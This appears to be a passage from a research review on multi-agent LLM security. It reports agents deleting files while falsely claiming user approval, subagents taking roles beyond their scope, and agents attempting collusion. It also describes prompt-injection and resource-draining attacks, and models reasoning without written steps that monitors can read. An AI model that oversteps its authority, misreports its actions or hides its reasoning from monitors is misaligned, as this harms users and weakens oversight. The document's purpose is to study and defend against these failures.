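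The theory predicts that an agent with a fixed wrong target does harm, but that an agent can help by temporarily pursuing a different target. Suppose the main agent starts at 0, aims for the right answer, 10, and covers a tenth of the remaining distance on each turn, so its first step takes it to 1. A helper that also covers a tenth of the distance to its target could then aim for 91, which would move the estimate straight to 10 and make up for the main agent's slow progress. Cosentino and colleagues show that a helper can speed up the main agent in this way by adjusting its target each turn.

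The helper has to know where the main agent should end up, whereas AutoInject inserts errors without any such plan. If an injected error helps, the other agents must supply the useful correction. The theory also covers a much simpler setting than a conversation. Its agents are single-layer transformers that fit linear relationships to data. The researchers tested its predictions on those models and on similar problems with GPT-5-mini. The theory explains how a deliberately wrong target can speed up progress, but not whether a language model will notice an error in another agent's code.

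## What these effects mean for the security of multi-agent systems

An agent in a multi-agent system reads other agents' messages, tool outputs, and outside documents. Any of these can contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model follows as if it were the user's instruction. Defences against these attacks depend on assumptions about what an attack looks like and what text can do. The effects of useless and false text weaken four of these assumptions to varying degrees.

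### Accuracy as a warning sign

Operators who monitor only whether a system completes its tasks assume that an attack will worsen its performance, and some security tests rely on the same assumption. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) counts an untargeted attack as successful if the group's final answer differs in meaning from the correct one. By that measure, an attack fails if the final answer is still correct, whatever else the agents did.

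Injected errors have occasionally raised a group's score, but chance could explain many of those gains. Much better evidence shows that an attack can leave performance almost unchanged. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied skills, reusable packages of instructions that agents can get from public repositories. In their example, a user asks for a summary of some files and wants to keep the originals. Malicious skills lead the agent to write the summary and then delete a file, falsely claiming that the user approved this. On GPT-5.4, such attacks caused the unwanted action in 84.3% of attempts, while the share of task checks that the agent passed changed by only 2.6 points on average.

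That study used single agents, whereas *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervisor with nine subagents. A malicious subagent tried to gain a role in tasks outside its assigned scope, such as a payment agent joining a task to send someone a greeting. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the malicious one acted alone, it gained a role in 72% of such tasks. The group's task success was one point higher than without the attack. That difference is too small to show that the attack helped, but a monitor looking for a drop in task success would have missed the attack. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, task success fell by 17 to 26 points, so operators would have had a better chance of noticing.

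*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reports that all five injection attacks it tested lowered task success, and that more successful attacks tended to lower it more, since carrying out the injected task can interfere with the user's task. A drop in accuracy is therefore worth investigating, but stable or rising accuracy doesn't show that a system is secure.

An invented example shows why accuracy and integrity need separate measurements. Integrity here means that the agents do only what the user has authorised. Suppose a group answers 200 questions about invoices and gets 140 right (70%) without sending any files to outsiders. An attacker then inserts a false figure and an instruction to send a file to an outside address. The false figure prompts the agents to check their sums, and these are the results:

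| Invented results under attack | File sent | File not sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50 | 98 | 148 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Accuracy rose to 74%, but the agents sent the file in 30% of cases. The share of questions they answered both correctly and safely fell from 70% to 49%.

The totals alone would not reveal this. With 148 correct answers and 60 files sent, the number of cases with both could be anything from 8 to 60. Testers therefore need to record both outcomes for each run. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, calculates a joint success rate:

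joint rate = (1/N) × sum over runs i of aᵢ × bᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if the attacker achieved their goal in run i, and bᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task. The joint rate in the invented example is 50/200, or 25%. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) also distinguishes task success without an attack from task success during one. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), attack success differed by 44.4 points while task success differed by only 0.8 points.

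To protect integrity, a defender can compare each action with the user's original request. Dong and colleagues prove that checking only the records that agents pass to one another is not enough. If FA is the chance of allowing a forbidden action and FD the chance of denying a permitted one, then

FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋),

where TV measures how much the records differ between permitted and forbidden cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for fully distinguishable. Suppose a record reads "summary finished, source file approved for deletion" whether or not the user allowed the deletion. TV is then 0, and a rule that allows 30% of forbidden deletions must deny 70% of permitted ones.

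Asking the model to make this comparison is only partly effective and lowers its performance on ordinary tasks. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check files written by skills against the original request, attack success fell from 84.3% to 59.1%, but the pass rate on tasks without an attack also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that prompting and restricted communication did not reduce the risk consistently, and recommend explicit mechanisms to enforce the limits of each agent's authority.

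### Passing on or removing useless text

Developers implicitly assume that meaningless text is harmless when their software copies every message into the next agent's prompt, and that nothing of value will be lost when they use a filter to delete suspicious text.

The experiments on filler and nonsense prompts contradict the first of these assumptions, but they tested only single models. We can infer from them that such text could pass through a group and affect one agent more than another. Optimised prompts transfer unevenly between models, which supports this inference.

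*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on removal, although for text that looks like an instruction rather than rows of dots. It measures how defences against prompt injection affect the rest of a task. In one task, the model must list the universities in a document that mentions two, and the researchers insert the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that follows the inserted text answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it lists only the original two. Ordinary tests of attack success score the last two outcomes the same, although only adding Stanford completes the task correctly.

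The benchmark has 1,168 such examples in translation, editing, extraction and counting. Security is the share of outputs that do not follow the inserted text, and fidelity is the share that do not ignore it. None of the 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings did well on both. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but 47.8% security. SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to disregard injected instructions, raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

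These are the results, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B with four defences. The rates don't have to add up to 100, because a model can answer the inserted question and also treat it as data.

| Defence | Followed | Ignored | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| ISE | 14.0 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| ASIDE | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 |
| SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |

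SecAlign and DefensiveTokens both stop nearly all the injections, but with DefensiveTokens the model drops the inserted text about twice as often as with SecAlign. The fidelity figures can also be too high, because they count refusals and incoherent replies as faithful. ASIDE's fidelity is 75.3%, although the model treated the text as data in only 39.6% of cases.

In 252 further scenarios, the inserted text came from a software tool. GPT-5.4 resisted every injection but had a fidelity of 67.1%. Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign had 98.0% security and 31.7% fidelity. Without SecAlign, the same model had 44.0% fidelity, so the defence caused only part of the low score. All these tests used attacks fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to a defence might do better.

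How readily a system should filter depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Hermon and colleagues show that deleting a suspicious passage is the better choice when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds

τ = C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec),

where C_fid is the cost of losing legitimate text and C_sec the cost of following an attack. If losing a sentence is nine times as costly as an attack, as it might be in translation, the system should delete only passages that are more than 90% likely to be unsafe. If an attack on a payment agent costs 99 times as much as a lost sentence, the threshold is 1%.

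Better training can reduce the trade-off between treating inserted text as data and refusing to follow it. Hermon and colleagues used SecAlign to train a model to prefer treating inserted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over following it. On editing, which they left out of this training, the model treated inserted text as data 80.6% of the time, up from 43.2%, and still followed it only about 1% of the time.

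Another option is CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted data from deciding which actions an agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) measured its effect on task success in a group with an orchestrator and four specialised agents. Protecting the agents individually lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Extending the protection to the whole group lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

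### What readable messages reveal

A monitor that reads agents' messages or reasoning can detect a harmful plan only if the plan appears in the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) states that the company relies partly on such monitoring to argue that its systems are safe. But language models can do useful computation over tokens that convey no information to a reader.

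The evidence for this is strongest for short calculations and recalled facts, but models can now do more without written working. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

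*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results from 凤凰网, states that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models solved only problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

The OpenAI study found that models reason better without written steps as their basic ability to predict text improves, so the trend will probably continue. It also describes the ability to reason without written steps as an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. The study doesn't show that agents in use are doing harmful work while sending harmless messages.

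Defenders can use messages as one source of evidence and also monitor actions, since agents must act to cause most kinds of harm. Defenders with access to a model's activations can also use them to recover some of the computation the model doesn't write out. Operators who rent a model through a commercial service usually don't have this access, so they have to rely more on limiting what each agent is allowed to do.

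### More computation as a defence

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that letting a model reason for longer can protect it against adversarial prompts. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks such as arithmetic. Each prompt contained a marked passage that the model was supposed to ignore. An attacker used this passage to try to make the model answer 42, or one more than the right answer. In many tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although the researchers had not trained it against these attacks.

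Longer reasoning helped most clearly when the rules were unambiguous. Attackers asking for help with misuse sometimes found wordings that did not clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning did not stop them. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response. The model must separate instructions from data, rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them to the case at hand. They found that extra reasoning helps with the last of these, but they did not study the other three. They also describe attacks that make a model reason less or waste its reasoning.

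Later studies confirm the benefit of longer reasoning but find further limits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open-weight models. When prompts explicitly told QwQ-32B to ignore injected instructions, the share it ignored rose from about 35% to 75% as they raised its reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning did not make the models refuse harmful requests more often.

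When Wu, Xiang and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, longer chains were less secure. A 14-billion-parameter model's score against injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token has at least a probability p of being one that the model should not reveal, the chance that a chain of L tokens contains such a token is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If each token independently has a 0.0001 probability of producing unwanted output, the chance of this happening at least once is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This matters most when the reasoning is visible and contains a secret. A model that repeats an injected instruction in order to reject it may not have caused any harm.

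*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust, so it can't replace training against attacks. In tests by Hermon and colleagues, low, medium and high reasoning settings raised security by an average of 6.3, 9.1 and 12.6 points, with little change in fidelity. Reasoning effort only partly protected against subagents that tried to exceed their role.

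In all these tests, the defender chooses how much computation to use, but an attacker can also force the defender to use more. Text that lengthens a small model's reasoning has even raised its accuracy, so a system can produce good answers while an attacker increases its computation. *OverThink* (2025) added decoy problems to the material that reasoning models read. The models still gave answers that were correct in context, but they used 13, 46 and 12 times as many reasoning tokens on three sets of questions.

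Token use can grow much faster when an agent uses tools repeatedly. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tool servers so that agents made many long calls before receiving the result they needed. In the most extreme case, output rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens per query to 57,255. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B completed the user's task at great length in 96.2% of cases, compared with a 98.1% success rate with the original tools. Dong and colleagues made agents repeat work, which multiplied token use by 2.2 to 36.4, depending on the model.

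Useless text in a tool's output can also cost money long after the agent has read it, because the software includes it in later prompts. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, calculate the total input over N calls as

N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2,

where P is the length of the initial prompt and T the length of each tool result. With 20 calls, a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 200 tokens, the total is 58,000. If an attacker pads each result to 2,000 tokens, it rises to 400,000.

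*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) points out that such an attack can succeed even if the agent completes its task. Yet according to *Clawdrain* (2026), evaluations rarely measure resource use separately from task completion and correctness. They should therefore measure it separately, alongside accuracy and integrity.

Deleting old tool results would limit the cost, but agents often need them. Agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results when Zhang, Xia and colleagues deleted the history, but 10 or 11 when they compressed it. The researchers also propose limits on prompt size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending, which the software checks before it calls the model again. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks they were tested on. Few developers seem to use such safeguards. Of 95 public code repositories for tool servers and their connections, 17 had at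 least one of these limits, only one limited cost, and none had all four.

A fixed limit can also interrupt legitimate work, and a very low one removes the protection that longer reasoning provides. Operators can set separate limits for reasoning and tool use, and require a task to stop without further action when it exceeds either.

### How often attacks on groups succeed

The cases in which false text helps are exceptions. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, ran 300 attacks on groups of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They used ten models and several ways of organising the groups. These are the average success rates over the ten models, in per cent, for three of those arrangements:

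| Attack | Central orchestrator | Fixed order of turns | Agents choose who is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82 | 79 | 68 |
| False claim of authority | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Malicious instruction in a tool result or document | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| One agent giving wrong or nonsensical output | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Two agents contradicting each other | 10 | 23 | 14 |
| Agents colluding | 4 | 13 | 3 |

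Collusion rarely succeeded, but in nearly all the unsuccessful runs the agents attempted the attack rather than refusing, and sometimes one of them completed its part. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, but the attacks on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that newer models can be just as vulnerable. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 31% for injections passed between agents and 28% for those that spread through the orchestrator.

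Kavathekar and colleagues measured task success only when agents were not under attack, so their results can't show whether any attack left it unchanged or raised it. The results do show that agents often carry out harmful instructions. Unwanted actions, lost content and inflated costs are demonstrated risks, at least in test environments.

Researchers infer many other risks from how the systems work. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats and compares them with 16 security frameworks. They argue that most frameworks still assume predictable control flow, clear trust boundaries, no memory between runs and recognisable hostile input. Agents that share memory and influence one another's reasoning violate all four assumptions.

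The list is weaker evidence of danger than its length suggests. The researchers used generative AI to propose about 1,700 possible threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, and an expert reviewed them for plausibility. One entry concerns an attacker who disturbs an agent's reasoning or choice of tools while its final answer stays harmless. Dong and colleagues' experiments demonstrate something close to this. Another concerns an attacker who times a dangerous request for when human reviewers are tired of approving actions. This is plausible, but its inclusion doesn't show that anyone has done it or how often it would work.

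Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework covers a majority of any category of threat, but also that the best one has 65.3% coverage overall. They may be using two definitions of coverage. Defenders can use the coverage scores to find topics that a framework omits, but the scores don't measure how likely an attack is or how much a framework would reduce the harm.
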